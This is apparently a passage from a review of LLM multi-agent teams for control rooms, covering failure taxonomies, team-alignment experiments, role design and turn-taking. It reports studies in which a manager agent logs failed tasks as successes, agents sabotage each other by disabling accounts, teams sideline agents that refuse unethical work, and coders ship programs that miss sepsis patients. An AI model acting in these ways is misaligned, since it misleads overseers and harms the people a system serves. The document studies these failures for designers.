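Scores alone don't show where a team went wrong. To find out, researchers usually start with MAST, a taxonomy of failures that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. An early version drew on just over 200 tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on the reliability of agents, describes a later dataset of more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven software frameworks. The taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The first covers faults in the system's design or instructions, and agents that disobey their roles. The second covers misalignment between agents, as when one ignores what another has told it. The third covers poor checking, which includes stopping before the work is complete. Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not remove all of these failures, because capable people also fail in badly organised institutions.

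Most of those runs involved tasks such as debugging code and solving mathematics problems. Bai, Ding and Taylor (2025), in *From Virtual Agents to Robot Teams*, used a setting closer to operations, a simulated emergency department in which a manager agent supervised three robots. One was to guide a clinician to the patient's room, another to read the clinician's ID card and the third to show the team's roles on a screen. Each robot was simulated by an agent that ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and used tools that returned scripted results.

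In the script's one failure, the first clinician was busy with an urgent call and did not respond. The navigation robot had to report this, and the manager had to find somebody else or call a human supervisor. Bai and colleagues ran the scenario ten times. The robot's report reached the manager, but the manager did not deal with it in any run. In one example it only repeated the message, and in some runs it recorded the task as a success.

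In five of the runs, the agents had a knowledge base that spelled out their roles, the tools each could use and the steps for recovering from a failure. It raised the average score from 45% to 73% of the available points, which the researchers awarded for behavior such as correct delegation and reporting, but it made no difference to how the agents handled the failure. The overall scores should be interpreted cautiously because one fault could count several times. In 11 of 30 checks, the manager did a robot's job itself, and the robot then also scored zero for tool use and reasoning. With five runs per condition, one old model and no single-agent comparison, the study cannot establish how often a current team would fail. It does show that a written recovery procedure and a correct report are not enough if the recipient does not act.

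Groups of more recent models still have trouble combining information that is divided among them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four share favour the wrong option, and the decisive facts are scattered among them. Groups of agents on the company's Mythos 5 model chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups on its other models in only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The trials are deliberately hard, but the same failure could occur in a control room if only one agent had read the calibration record that explains an unusual temperature reading.

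Anthropic gave three agents the same program to translate, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents mistook one another's changes for deliberate interference and began sabotaging each other, for instance by disabling accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while with two older models, most conflicts ended by force or were never resolved. Newer models seem better at noticing that a conflict comes from clashing instructions, though the more capable ones could also lock the others out before making peace.

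### When a team drops the safety goal

A team can also work together smoothly and produce something that a single agent would have refused to. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. Ten were consulting tasks based on conduct for which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One was to propose how a regional bank could increase its profits, which Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. The other two of the 12 tasks were to write software.

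On average, the teams did better on the business goals than single agents but followed Anthropic's published guidelines for its models' behaviour less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of that lead came from refusals to write the proposal, which were scored as perfectly ethical, but without them the lead was still 2.27 points. Another model gave most of the scores, so the researchers also had people rate 74 proposals without knowing which design had produced them. The human ratings agreed only moderately with the model's (a correlation of 0.57), but they showed the same gap.

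In the transcripts, when some agents refused to take part in a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on among themselves. This made the objection less likely to reach the agent that wrote the final version, which is worrying for anyone who wants a dissenting agent on the team.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and a solution in *Aligning AI Teams*. The two studies share several researchers and some data, so the second continues the first rather than independently replicating it. Its main task concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents receive records of 400 intensive-care patients and write a program that decides whether to treat or discharge each new patient. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500 and a missed case of sepsis is fatal. The researchers then run the program on 100 more records, 28 of them from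 patients with sepsis.

The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases, and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program can meet both. To catch 95% of 28 cases it has to treat at least 27 people, so even a perfect program would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

An average of $1,000 pays for 14 treatments, so a program that stays within the budget can catch at most half of the cases. The agents know both goals and have to decide which to sacrifice. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program catches. Since a program that treated everybody would score 100%, the score reflects which goal the agents put first more than how well they recognise sepsis.

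In the single-agent arrangement, one coder had the whole task. The team had a project manager and eight coders, all running the same model, each with its own context. The manager split the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders worked in shared files at the same time but could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

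On Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models, the team's safety score was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's. Among 28 patients with sepsis, that is 16 or 17 more missed cases. The drop was 36 points on Opus 4.7, 35 on Opus 4.6, about 5 on Opus 4.1 and about 1 on Sonnet 4.6. The drop seemed to grow with capability on this task, but not on the study's second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to trade readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest drop there, at 3 points, while the other models dropped by 12 to 17. A model's behavior alone, or in a team on one task, is evidently a poor guide to its behavior in a team on another task.

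### Whose job is the whole system?

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for bystanders' tendency to do less in an emergency when others who might act are present. In the sepsis team, each coder could finish its own part correctly while nobody ran the complete program to see how many patients it missed. A coder who did see the problem could regard it as somebody else's. This is partly good behaviour, because developers usually want agents to keep to their assigned jobs.

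To test the explanation, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was harming patients, and tried to fix it. The model had to support each entry with a quotation. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix what they found.

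Across all five models and 1,054 runs of six arrangements, the single agent led the basic team by an average of 24.1 points. In a regression that controlled for testing, discovery and fixing, the lead shrank to 3.9 points, a reduction of 84%. This is good evidence, but it has limits. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the three behaviours, so the 84% is not the share of the gap that diffusion of responsibility caused. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the same three behaviours accounted for just 16% of the gap.

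The remedies are more useful to a designer. The table shows how much four of them raise the safety score over the basic team, in percentage points. The column for one agent shows how much higher a single agent scores than the basic team, which is the gap a remedy has to close.

| Model | One agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety document | Team with safety lead | Team with lead and document |
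|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 54 | 54 | 79 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | −3 | 7 | 38 | 36 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 6 | 11 | −1 | 11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 19 |

All nine agents could read and write in the group chat, the study's closest equivalent to a shared room. The chat nearly closed the gap for Mythos Preview, closed less than half of it for Opus 4.7 and did not narrow it for Opus 4.6. Better models may use a shared channel more effectively, but the channel alone is not a dependable safeguard.

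No form of review that Srinivasan and colleagues tried closed the gap. They tested separate reviewers for each coder, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not help either, nor did having coders pass their concerns to the manager.

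The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file, including other coders' work. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the task. The only remedy that worked reliably was to use both. A lead made it more likely that somebody tested the program and fixed it. The document had almost no effect on testing, but appears to have made each coder more cautious in its own part. On the consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead raised the scores of teams running Opus 4.1 above the single agent's.

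On Mythos Preview, the team with both remedies caught more cases than the single agent. Because the two goals conflict, it will also have spent more on treatment. The remedies moved the team's choice towards safety, as intended, but this is no evidence that they produced a better program. In a control room, an agent with the same leaning might raise a great many alarms.

### From software teams to a crew on shift

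The sepsis teams built software and did not treat patients. Nothing changed during the minutes or hours they worked, and any agent could test the program on records with known answers. An agent advising a reactor crew has no known answers for the next half hour. The percentages from these studies therefore don't transfer to a ward or a control room. The equal reasoning budget in Kim and colleagues' comparison doesn't transfer either, because a plant could afford more tokens but would be short of time and operators' attention.

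The gap in responsibility is more likely to transfer, because it comes from how the work is divided. The three agents in the drifting-temperature example could each be right about their own part without any of them checking whether the action the crew was considering was safe for the plant as a whole. In an existing crew, the unit supervisor is responsible for that check, and the technical advisor provides an independent one. Neither study tested how their presence affects the gap. It might close the gap, or widen it if each agent assumes the supervisor will notice any problem.

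The successful remedy is also hard to copy. The safety lead could fix the fault in anyone's files, but a technical advisor does not operate equipment, and an advisory agent presumably would not either. The agent would have to report its concern to someone with authority. Two similar arrangements worked poorly. Having coders pass concerns to the manager did not close the gap, and in the simulated emergency department the manager ignored the robot's report all ten times. In both cases the manager was a language model. A human supervisor may well respond better to a clear warning that arrives in time and stands out from the other messages, but only an experiment with real operators could establish this.

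## The roles agents can fill in an operating team

An agent's report helps a supervisor only if the supervisor knows what the agent was assigned to check and what it left to others. Designers make this clear by giving each agent a role. The roles below come from design studies, mainly Hildebrandt's, which report no trials with a working crew.

### Obligations instead of personalities

Hildebrandt treats agents' roles as "scoped obligations". His alarm monitor, for example, must report changes in the alarms and unresolved patterns, but it may not work out the procedure strategy without consulting the procedure agent. The easiest way to give a model a role is to describe a character, such as a senior reactor engineer with thirty years' experience. That changes how the model's answers sound but gives it no more plant data, and Hildebrandt warns that such an agent can seem authoritative simply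 because its prompt calls it a specialist.

Engineers can check whether an agent has met an obligation. For example, they can compare the alarm system's log with the agent's messages and count the changes it missed. They can't measure how experienced or sceptical it was in this way. An obligation may also need to come with some power, like that of the safety lead in the sepsis experiments.

Hildebrandt wants to keep the rights to speak, claim expertise, summarise and recommend separate, but a job title tends to bundle them. Reactor crews already separate such rights among people, since the technical advisor can give advice but cannot operate equipment. The *Glossary* of Hildebrandt's wiki, though, calls an agent's standing instructions a "soul prompt", which suggests the kind of character he argues against.

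### Nine roles and their limits

Hildebrandt sets explicit limits for the coordinator, alarm monitor, procedure agent, listener and adversarial reviewer. His wiki page *Emergency Response*, which covers events such as a loss of reactor coolant, adds the projection agent and the synthesiser. The coordination monitor follows from his air traffic design, which requires agents to stay coherent with one another and the system to monitor itself. For these three roles and the equipment specialist, the table extends his rules to details he does not specify.

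| Role | Inputs | Output | Speaks when | May not claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Specialists' reports, human decisions, open questions | Short briefings on the whole situation; requests for evidence | The operator asks, the overall picture changes or agents disagree | That agents agree when they don't, or that it can order plant actions |
| Alarm monitor | Active, new and unacknowledged alarms, and which came first | A list of changes with their times | An alarm or its priority changes | What caused the alarms, or which procedure applies |
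| Procedure agent | Current procedures and the plant readings they refer to | The relevant section, its entry conditions and cautions | Someone asks, or a procedure becomes relevant | That a condition is met, without a current reading |
| Listener to operator talk | Transcribed conversation | Possible commitments, questions and uncertainties | The crew leaves a question open, or someone asks for a summary | That something is true because somebody said it |
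| Equipment specialist | Status, trends and maintenance records for one system | An assessment of that system | The system's condition changes, or someone asks | Anything about the rest of the plant |
| Projection agent | Current readings and a plant simulator | Possible future states, with times and assumptions | A projection reaches a limit, or someone asks | That a forecast is an observation |
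| Adversarial reviewer | Other agents' claims and their evidence | A short, specific objection | A claim is unsupported, out of date or ignores an alternative | That a conclusion is wrong, without evidence |
| Synthesiser | The specialists' assessments | One combined assessment, including disagreements | The specialists have reported, or their evidence changes | New findings of its own |
| Coordination monitor | Message logs, response times and the age of each agent's data | Warnings about silent agents, endless exchanges and unresolved conflicts | It detects one of these problems | Anything about the plant |

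Some of this work doesn't need an LLM. Ordinary software can detect a changed alarm or an agent that has stopped responding more dependably than an LLM can. The LLM is useful for the next step, such as describing what forty simultaneous alarms have in common. Hildebrandt likewise allows a fixed rule to be used, instead of an agent, to determine whether a discussion is making progress.

Unlike the other agents, the projection agent gets its numbers from physics software. *Emergency Response* couples it to RELAP5, a program that simulates how coolant and heat move through a reactor. The agent would start from the current readings, choose which cases to run (such as the loss of one pump or two) and describe the results. This is safer than asking a language model to predict a pressure, but the agent can still start from an old reading or choose the wrong case, so the crew needs to see the assumptions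 next to the forecast.

The listener's input is the least reliable of all the inputs. Transcription software can mishear an equipment name, attribute a remark to the wrong person or drop the "not" from "the pump is not available". Operators also think aloud and abandon ideas halfway through. Hildebrandt therefore has the listener collect possible commitments and questions for the crew to confirm. He also wants explicit rules on consent, privacy and how long the plant keeps the transcripts.

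The coordinator and synthesiser roles overlap, but a coordinator also decides whom to ask and keeps track of the situation over time, while a synthesiser only combines the specialists' reports. *Emergency Response* adds another agent, the "SA Bridge", which turns the agents' combined output into summaries that operators can take in quickly. This split keeps each job small, but a doubt raised by one specialist could be lost in two rounds of rewriting before an operator reads the summary. A small operating team would probably do better with one agent for all three jobs.

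An adversarial reviewer instructed only to find fault will find some in every message, and the crew will soon stop reading its objections. Hildebrandt's reviewer must stay silent when a conclusion has enough support for its purpose.

The roles would not normally all run at once. *Emergency Response* uses only some of its agents in normal operation, more in an intermediate mode for abnormal conditions, and typically seven in an emergency. Several of the seven may be specialists in fields such as reactor physics or electrical systems.

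Experiments on such roles are rare. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* compared a single agent with a team of a leader, a planner and an executor on a simulated reactor trip and restart, with 100 trials of each. Using three roles raised completion from 66.12% to 78.46%. This suggests that dividing up a procedure can help, but the agents operated the simulated plant themselves, so the experiment doesn't test any of the advisory roles above.

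### A role instruction written out

Hildebrandt recommends writing role prompts like operating instructions that state the agent's scope, its tools and sources, when it should speak or stay silent, and which claims it may not make. An instruction for a procedure agent might read as follows, with illustrative numbers that a plant would replace with its own.

> **Scope.** You are the procedure agent for Unit 1. Find the procedure sections that apply now and show the crew their entry conditions, cautions and decision points. Do not recommend a strategy, diagnose a fault or predict what the plant will do. **Tools.** You can search the approved procedures and read plant values, but you cannot change a plant setting or mark a procedure step as complete. **Evidence.** Give the procedure number, revision and section for every quotation, and keep your interpretation separate from the quoted text.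 State that an entry condition is met only if you have read the relevant value within the last 60 seconds, and give the value and the time. Otherwise write "not checked". **When to speak.** Answer questions from the operators and the coordinator. Speak unprompted if a reading meets the entry condition of a procedure that the crew has not opened. Use no more than four lines unless an operator asks for more. **When to escalate.** Alert the unit supervisor if two procedures in use require incompatible actions, if the crew is using an outdated revision, or if you find you gave the crew wrong information. If you notice something important outside your scope, send the coordinator the observation and its time, without an explanation. **When to stay silent.** Do not comment if nothing within your scope has changed or if another agent has already given the same reference. If someone asked you directly,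 log a pass message with the reason. If the question was outside your scope, name the person or agent responsible for it.

The line about observations outside the agent's scope addresses a drawback of narrow roles that the sepsis teams showed. A procedure agent that reads a falling pump pressure should not ignore it, but diagnosing the pump is outside its role.

### Role drift

Suppose the water level in a tank is falling and an operator asks which procedure applies. The procedure agent finds the right one and quotes its entry conditions. The operator then asks whether to start the second pump now or wait. A model trained to be helpful may well answer with a guess, in the same tone and format as the quotation. The coordinator includes the guess in its next briefing as the procedure agent's recommendation, so it appears to have the authority of a written procedure, and no software reports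 an error.

Hildebrandt calls this "unearned role expansion". In his other examples, an alarm agent goes from listing alarms to explaining what caused them, and a coordinator smooths away a minority objection. The manager agent in the simulated emergency department similarly left its role when it did the robots' jobs itself. He also describes a related problem, authority drift, in which people and other agents start to treat a useful agent as an authority on matters outside its role, even if the agent has followed its instructions perfectly.

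Forbidding the behaviour in the prompt is the simplest restraint and probably the weakest, because it relies on the model to recognise that it is drifting. Limiting an agent's tools stops it from carrying out a strategy but not from writing one. Requiring the procedure agent to cite a procedure section or a timed reading in every message should work better, because a recommendation to start the pump would have nothing to cite and even a simple program could flag it. The adversarial reviewer can then ask where the recommendation came from.

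*Emergency Response* also prevents the agents from expanding their own role. The change from normal to abnormal or emergency mode, which brings in more agents, depends on plant conditions that people have defined in advance, not on an agent's opinion that the situation is serious. All these restraints are sensible, but Hildebrandt has not measured how well any of them works.

### A Dutch design in which the job changes with the time available

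Hildebrandt divides the agents' work mainly by subject, while Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, divide it by how soon a problem will arrive. Two of the three work for TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Wind and solar power make flows on the grid harder to predict, and operators increasingly have to prevent overloaded lines.

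The AI in this study is an optimiser, not an LLM agent. TenneT's control room already uses a version called GridOptions, which recommends changes to the grid to prevent congestion. It presents evidence for and against several options, but the operators cannot send it constraints or ask it to refine a plan. Koster and colleagues wanted two-way communication between the operators and the optimiser.

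In two control room sessions, senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud. Their decisions depended strongly on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast. A problem expected tomorrow leaves plenty of time but may never occur, while an overload happening now is certain and urgent. The researchers designed a different division of work for each timeframe.

| Timeframe | Operator | Optimiser |
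|---|---|---|
| Real time, after an unexpected outage | Restricts the search to one region, sets a limit of under five minutes and chooses a plan | Searches quickly and shows the options with their trade-offs |
| Later the same day | Keeps the promising parts of a plan, asks for further steps and adopts a staged set of plans | Recalculates after each request, then checks the plan against new forecasts and warns if it is losing its effect |
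| The next day | Selects forecasts that differ and looks for a plan that would work for both | Calculates plans for each forecast and tests them against the other |

Koster and colleagues then designed an interface with one panel for forecast congestion, one for the operator's saved plans and one for tracking repeated calculations. They don't report testing it with operators, and two sessions at one company are a narrow basis for a design. But the point about time should apply to LLM agents too. A projection agent should give one usable answer when four minutes are left but can help the operator compare several possible futures when a day is left, so a fixed role instruction would need to allow for both.

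### Teammate or tool?

Koster and colleagues call their design human-AI teaming, though it could equally be called a calculation tool that accepts constraints. Researchers and regulators disagree about whether "team" is the right word for this kind of work.

Arguments for counting agents as team members usually start from a definition of a team. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an Australian Army journal article about soldiers working with robots and drones, describes a team as a group with clear roles and distributed expertise whose members depend on one another to reach a goal. It cites studies in which a machine counts as a team member if it can take on roles and responsibilities and work interdependently. A procedure agent has a role, and the coordinator cannot complete a briefing without it, but whether it can have responsibilities is disputed.

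Other researchers also require some autonomy. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 review by O'Neill and colleagues that sets the minimum at level 5 or 6 of a ten-level scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its own suggestion once a human approves it. Agents that only read data and give advice, as in Hildebrandt's nuclear workroom, would be just below level 5.

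A more practical argument is that the word leads designers to ask useful questions. Klein and colleagues asked what people need from a partner in joint work, and concluded that machines must be observable, predictable and directable. Hildebrandt follows them in arguing that an agent is not a safe team member, and only adds to the crew's coordination work, if it cannot show what it knows, when it knew it and what it is allowed to do.

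The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes the opposite view. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* has a principle called "Avoid Personification", which treats AI as an algorithm or a computer and never as a human. Under this principle, AI can perform autopilot functions, but it cannot be a copilot or part of crew resource management, the aviation term for how a crew works together and uses everything available to it. The roadmap also avoids speaking of trust in AI.

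The FAA gives two reasons not to call software a crew member. First, when software takes over a task from a pilot, responsibility for that task moves to the system's designer. Calling the software a crew member obscures this by suggesting that the software itself could be responsible. If a procedure agent wrongly reports that a condition is met and the crew acts on it, saying "the agent made a mistake" doesn't identify anyone who is accountable. Second, people who think of a machine as a person will expect it to fail like one. A tired colleague slows down or sounds unsure, but an LLM agent can be wrong in fluent prose. The FAA wants pilots to understand that they cannot reason or negotiate with a system that contains AI.

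The FAA's warning is sounder than the way it is worded. An operator can argue with an LLM agent and may get a better answer by doing so. But models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, so an agent that changes its answer may have been right the first time.

Supporters of the team view can reply that membership doesn't imply equality. The experts whom Yurrita and colleagues consulted called the relation between humans and agents intrinsically asymmetric and wanted separate requirements for each. The Australian article also distinguishes the two, describing their goals as "aligned" rather than "shared" because the person has an operational aim while the machine optimises a mathematical function. This contrast is weaker for LLM agents, which receive their goals in words, but those goals still come from their developers and instructions. It remains unclear how much the label itself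 affects operators. The FAA relies on aviation's experience with automation and cites no experiment in which crews used the same system under two descriptions.

European regulators use the word the FAA avoids. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, published guidance that described its second level of AI as "human-AI teaming" and listed the management of shared operational authority among the main challenges. The current scheme of EASA has four levels:

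- **Level 0** automates the gathering and analysis of information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions.
- **Level 1** supports a person who gathers information, analyses it or makes decisions.
- **Level 2** makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3** operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

Level 2 covers both cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI helps a person achieve that person's own goal. For example, a controller might tell a system to keep two aircraft apart by adjusting their speeds. In collaboration, the person and the AI pursue a shared goal, perhaps by working out together how to route traffic around a storm. The human can override the AI in both cases. Researchers don't always use the words this way. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues,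 2025) uses "cooperation" for joint work towards agreed goals, which is closer to what EASA means by collaboration.

On this scale, agents that only advise a crew would apparently be at Level 1, regardless of how many there are or how much they communicate. A system moves up to Level 2 when it has the authority to decide or act. EASA is now turning the scheme into rules. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2026) reports on a first regulatory proposal that covers both AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming. EASA (2026) has also consulted on extending its guidance to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent.

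The two regulators differ more in vocabulary than in substance. The FAA accepts that AI may control particular flight functions, and EASA keeps a human in charge of a Level 2 system. The FAA has the better argument on responsibility, because licensing and legal action cannot hold an agent accountable. But research on teams can help a designer decide how five agents and a crew should share the news that a pump has failed, while treating the agents as tools offers little help with that decision. Designers can use this research without presenting agents as colleagues. A screen label such as "procedure agent" describes what the software does, whereas a human name or rank would encourage the confusion the FAA warns about.

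### Twenty-four guidelines for human-agent teams

Yurrita and colleagues developed their guidelines in three steps, beginning with a workshop for 15 experts, about half of them specialists in AI and the rest in how people work with it. The experts watched a video of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, and turned existing design guidelines into requirements for a version that could work in a team. They concluded that the new guidelines should also address the humans, treat humans and agents differently, and account for how a team changes over time.

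The researchers then searched a large computing library for experiments on people working with LLMs. Of the 241 papers they found, 93 met their criteria. They extracted 481 recommendations, many overlapping, and combined them with the workshop's ideas into 27 guidelines. Finally, ten other experts applied the guidelines to stories in which an assistant for health, coding, legal work or travel had gone wrong. Five answered a survey and five talked through their reasoning. The researchers discarded one survey response. They merged overlapping guidelines, which left 24.

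The guidelines address the agent, the person working with it, the team's designer and the organisation. At the start, they recommend agents that fit the organisation's needs and existing systems, a clear statement of what each agent can and cannot do, and training for staff. During the work, the person and agent should break down the task together. Messages should be direct and practical, and include data sources and signs of uncertainty. The team should be able to see what the agent is doing and correct it if it strays from the goal. Afterwards, somebody should record the lessons, and the organisation should audit the team periodically. Other guidelines concern learning from feedback and the emotional side of teamwork.

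The experts' doubts improved two of the guidelines. They feared that explanations from an agent might make people rely on it too much, so the guideline on checking its output now asks for "information" instead of explanations. They also questioned whether agents should show emotional intelligence, so the guideline on adapting to people's emotional needs now ends with "when appropriate".

Much of this would suit a control room, but the advice that agents should learn from past interactions needs care. The FAA distinguishes AI that is fixed before use from AI that keeps learning during use, because nobody can approve every version of a system that keeps changing. A plant could still use feedback to revise its agents, as long as it tested each new version before the crew used it.

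The guidelines are based on expert opinion and published research, not on a comparison of teams that did and didn't follow them. All 25 experts worked at academic institutions, and none of the four stories was set in a control room. The experts found the guidelines most relevant to coding and legal work and least relevant to the travel assistant, where one expert asked who the team was supposed to be. None of the 24 headings covers what to do when two agents disagree or when five answer the same question at once.

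## Who speaks, when and to whom

People in a meeting rarely all answer a question at once, even when nobody assigns turns. Agents in a shared chat don't have this habit, so designers have to give them rules for taking turns. The rules below come mainly from Hildebrandt's untested design, and the experiments on timing used games, planning chats and online meetings, not control rooms.

### How people take turns

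Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, studied tape recordings of ordinary talk. One person usually speaks at a time, although nobody fixes the order or length of turns beforehand. Their explanation is a short set of rules that apply whenever the speaker reaches a possible ending, such as the end of a sentence:

1. If the speaker has selected someone, for example by asking that person a question, the person selected has the right and the duty to speak next.
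2. Otherwise anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on until the next possible ending, where the rules apply again.

The first person to start speaking gets the turn, so two people sometimes start at once. The overlap is short because one hears the other and stops. The rules set no maximum length for a turn, but listeners can limit it by speaking up at a point where the speaker could be finished.

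Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) used the word "repair" for the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* showed that speakers fix most of their own slips before the turn is over. Listeners usually wait for the turn to end and then immediately say "huh?" or "who?", or repeat part of the sentence. They have to be quick because "who?" makes sense only right after the sentence it is about.

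A missing reply also carries meaning. *Sequencing in Conversational Openings* (Schegloff, 1968) analysed summonses, such as calling someone's name or ringing their telephone. A summons makes an answer expected, a link Schegloff called conditional relevance. Silence after a summons therefore counts as a missing answer, not just a pause, and the caller may try again or conclude that the other person is angry.

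Hildebrandt applies the idea to control rooms, where a warning requires an acknowledgement and possibly action. If an agent warns that a pump is losing pressure and nobody responds, the crew may be dealing with the pump or may not have seen the message. Software could keep the warning open until a person acknowledges it, repeating it a few times and then alerting somebody else if nobody does. Another agent's "noted" should not close the warning, because it doesn't show that an operator has read the message.

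### Why free conversation among agents fails

Suppose an operator asks whether feedwater pump B is available, and the software sends the question to five agents. A person would stop on hearing a colleague begin to answer, but each agent writes from a snapshot that contains the question and none of the other replies, so the operator gets five answers. Slower agents may still be answering after the matter is settled. Having several answers also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the operator types "no, that's wrong" under all five, the agents have to guess which one is meant.

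Reply loops occur when the software treats each agent's message as a reason to call another agent and has no rule for when to stop. One agent answers the operator, a second comments on the answer, the first responds to the comment, and so on. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), pairs of models talked for up to 25 turns without a human. Most of the conversations ended with the two models repeating each other's last message until they reached the turn limit. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents with access to email and the chat service Discord also fell into loops that used up computing resources.

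Developers do not always limit the number of turns in a group chat between agents. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scan of 6,549 agent projects that flagged 74 possible endless loops in 47 projects. Unlimited turns in group chat was one of three causes that together accounted for 69% of the findings. Fewer than 1% of the projects were flagged, but in a control room even a short loop could push an important message off the screen.

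Agents can also lose their roles in long exchanges. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents, mostly about transactions. In up to 70% of them, depending on the model and the subject, an agent abandoned its role and began to mirror its partner. This happened as conversations grew past about seven agent turns. Requiring replies in a structured format reduced the rate to 9%.

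Agents write too much because training rewards helpful answers, and a long answer can look helpful when judged on its own, though five together may not help anyone. A listener can interrupt a rambling colleague, but an agent's message usually arrives complete.

An agent may be silent because the message never reached it, because it timed out, or because it decided it had nothing to add. People who are used to colleagues voicing disagreement may take silence for consent in all three cases. Saying too little is not rare. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found communication failures in the records of 456 runs by teams of agents. In 186 of them, an agent contributed little or nothing of use, and in 156 the agents did not properly challenge or use evidence. Simply telling agents to say less could therefore make communication worse.

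### Can agents choose their own moment?

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied the timing of a model's messages separately from their content. In groups of two to four, 89 people held 35 typed conversations in which they planned trips and events or discussed research. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as the price of a hotel, and marked when they would have welcomed each one. The researchers then replayed the conversations to 15 models one turn at a time. After each turn, the model had to decide whether to send a given message at that point.

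The models chose a turn that some participant considered ideal in 19.0% of cases. In 46.4% they spoke before any participant's acceptable period had begun, and in only 1.0% after every participant's had ended. They did much better in hindsight, choosing an ideal turn 57.8% of the time when they could read the whole conversation first. Their written reasoning suggests that they speak too soon because they rarely consider waiting. About 93% of their justifications for speaking were that the message was relevant, and 0.14% weighed the option of waiting.

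The task is hard for people too. Outsiders who made the same decisions live chose an ideal turn 23.7% of the time and were early in 39.7% of cases. In a control room, unlike in a trip-planning chat, an early warning usually does less harm than a late one. It is more worrying that models treat relevance as a sufficient reason to speak, because in an emergency all five agents may have something relevant to say.

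In *Who speaks next?* (Nonomura and Mori, 2025), four agents played a murder mystery game in which they had to share clues, and letting them compete for the turn did not work well. In one version, each agent rated the importance of what it wanted to say from 0 to 9, and the agent with the highest rating spoke. Almost every rating was 7, 8 or 9, and in one sample conversation a single agent asked questions for five turns running, which left the others no chance to answer. In another version, an agent that had just been asked a question had to answer it, as in the first of Sacks and colleagues' rules, and ratings decided only the remaining turns. Over 50 conversations of ten turns each, the version with ratings alone had between one and eight remarks per conversation that broke the flow, while the version with the answering rule typically had about one. A language model counted these remarks,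 the agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and no humans took part, but the difference was large.

The most encouraging results come from a system that leaves part of the decision to speak to a fixed rule instead of the model. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that joins online meetings by voice and has read a document the group is discussing. After each remark, one model call checks whether the group has missed or misstated something in the document, and another checks whether the participants have already corrected it. The rule lets the agent speak only if the problem persists, which copies the human habit of letting people correct themselves first. The agent then waits for a pause or raises a hand on the screen, and it stops at once if somebody talks over it.

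In simulated discussions, the agent Jarvis stayed silent in 97% of cases where people had corrected their own mistake. It spoke up in 91% of cases where the group lacked a fact and 77% where someone had stated one wrongly. In live meetings with 23 participants, 85% of its interventions came within two turns of the problem, and 163 of 164 were at least partly correct. When asked, participants preferred an agent that raised its hand to one that simply spoke. Jarvis had an easier job than the models in Wang and colleagues' test because it could check every claim against a document and was the only agent present. A delay of two turns might be too long in an emergency.

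Training may improve models' judgement about when to speak. *When2Speak* (2026), a dataset of artificial group conversations in which an agent must choose between speaking and silence, cites a benchmark study of real conversations which found that models need explicit training to make this choice. In *Time to Talk* (2025), an agent chose when to write in games of Mafia, a party game of hidden roles, and only 59.6% of the human players could identify it afterwards. But natural timing isn't necessarily useful to an operator, who needs to know which messages come from an agent and to receive them at the right moment.

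### Rooms, addresses and queues

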